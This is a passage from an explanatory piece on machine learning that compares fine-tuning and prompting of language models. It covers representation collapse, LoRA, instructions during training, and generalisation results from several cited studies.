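Some language models meet the conditions of the theory better than others. McCoy and colleagues gave each BERT a new classifier with random weights, which corresponds to starting with an arbitrary v. A developer who instead trains a model to write "positive" or "negative" keeps the pretrained output matrix. After a review, that matrix already gives those words a reasonable probability, so training starts from a better point and the features should need less correction.

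However, keeping the output matrix fixed isn't enough by itself. As the fourth row of the table shows, if v has an unsuitable value and can't change, all of the adjustment has to come from the features. Confavreux and colleagues froze the output matrix, and the representations still collapsed. Their labels were deliberately meaningless, so pretraining gave the output matrix no basis for connecting "Baz" with one side of a line. Freezing the matrix might help more with ordinary label words.

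LoRA doesn't remove the problem either, because its low-rank correction can still change the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones. In the one-feature example, a rank-one correction can make the same change as full fine-tuning. This is consistent with the finding that LoRA reduced the collapse but didn't prevent it.

A clear instruction during fine-tuning might work like the probing stage. If the instruction already lets the model answer most training examples correctly, the first gradients will be small and the features should move less. To test this, a researcher could fine-tune one copy of the model on reviews alone and another on reviews with an instruction that names the task, until both reach the same accuracy. They could then measure how far each copy's activations had moved from the pretrained model's, on reviews like the training data and on reviews of something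 else, such as restaurants. The theory predicts that the copy trained without the instruction will show a larger difference in movement between the two kinds of review, and lower accuracy on restaurant reviews.

### Which shift, how much data and what kind of training

The case that fine-tuning produces more stable features than prompting is strongest when only the wording or order of the prompt changes. The evidence from Raja and Vats is too weak to establish this, but the prompted model's tendency to continue an alternating pattern is a real weakness that fine-tuning can avoid. A developer who expects many formats would still benefit from including several of them in the training data, because the training loss doesn't reward a model for handling formats absent from that data.

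Published comparisons give conflicting results on whether prompting or fine-tuning generalises better to new inputs for the same task. Confavreux and colleagues cite a controlled study by Lampinen and colleagues, *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), as showing that prompting can generalise better on a range of tasks. According to their summary, fine-tuning performed similarly in some settings with augmented data and regularisation, which suggests that changing the weights doesn't inherently cause the deficit. They also cite a 2024 study by Yin and colleagues, in which prompting did better on tasks with implicit patterns even when fine-tuning had more data.

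However, Doimo and colleagues cite work by Mosbach and colleagues (2023) that compared fine-tuning and prompting in models of the same size. With enough training data, fine-tuning could be more robust out of distribution, especially in medium-sized models. Some earlier studies that favoured prompting had compared a large prompted model with a smaller fine-tuned one, so part of prompting's advantage may have come from model size.

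Prompting is safer if the new data bring a new task. Removing the prompt restores the original features, whereas fine-tuning may have weakened features that the training task did not need. Confavreux and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will hinder transfer to other tasks for this reason. They didn't test the prediction, but it fits Chou and colleagues' finding that image networks with overly compressed classes did worse on new categories.

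The amount of data matters, but there is no fixed number of examples at which fine-tuning becomes better than prompting. On MMLU, the examples for prompting came from a pool of 285 questions, five for each subject. Doimo and colleagues used 1,439 questions to fine-tune Llama 3 8B to about the same accuracy as prompting. The fine-tuned model scored 94.8% on its training questions and 64.8% on the test. On the number task, prompting and fine-tuning improved at about the same rate from the same examples. A model that already knows most of what a task requires may need only a few examples to show it the format, but when the labels are arbitrary, prompting has less existing knowledge to draw on.

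All of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers it produces itself, may change the representations by a different amount, so the same collapse may not occur. For supervised fine-tuning, LoRA has a practical advantage apart from any effect on the collapse, because the developer can store the correction BA separately, add it to the weights for the task it was trained on, and leave it out for everything else.
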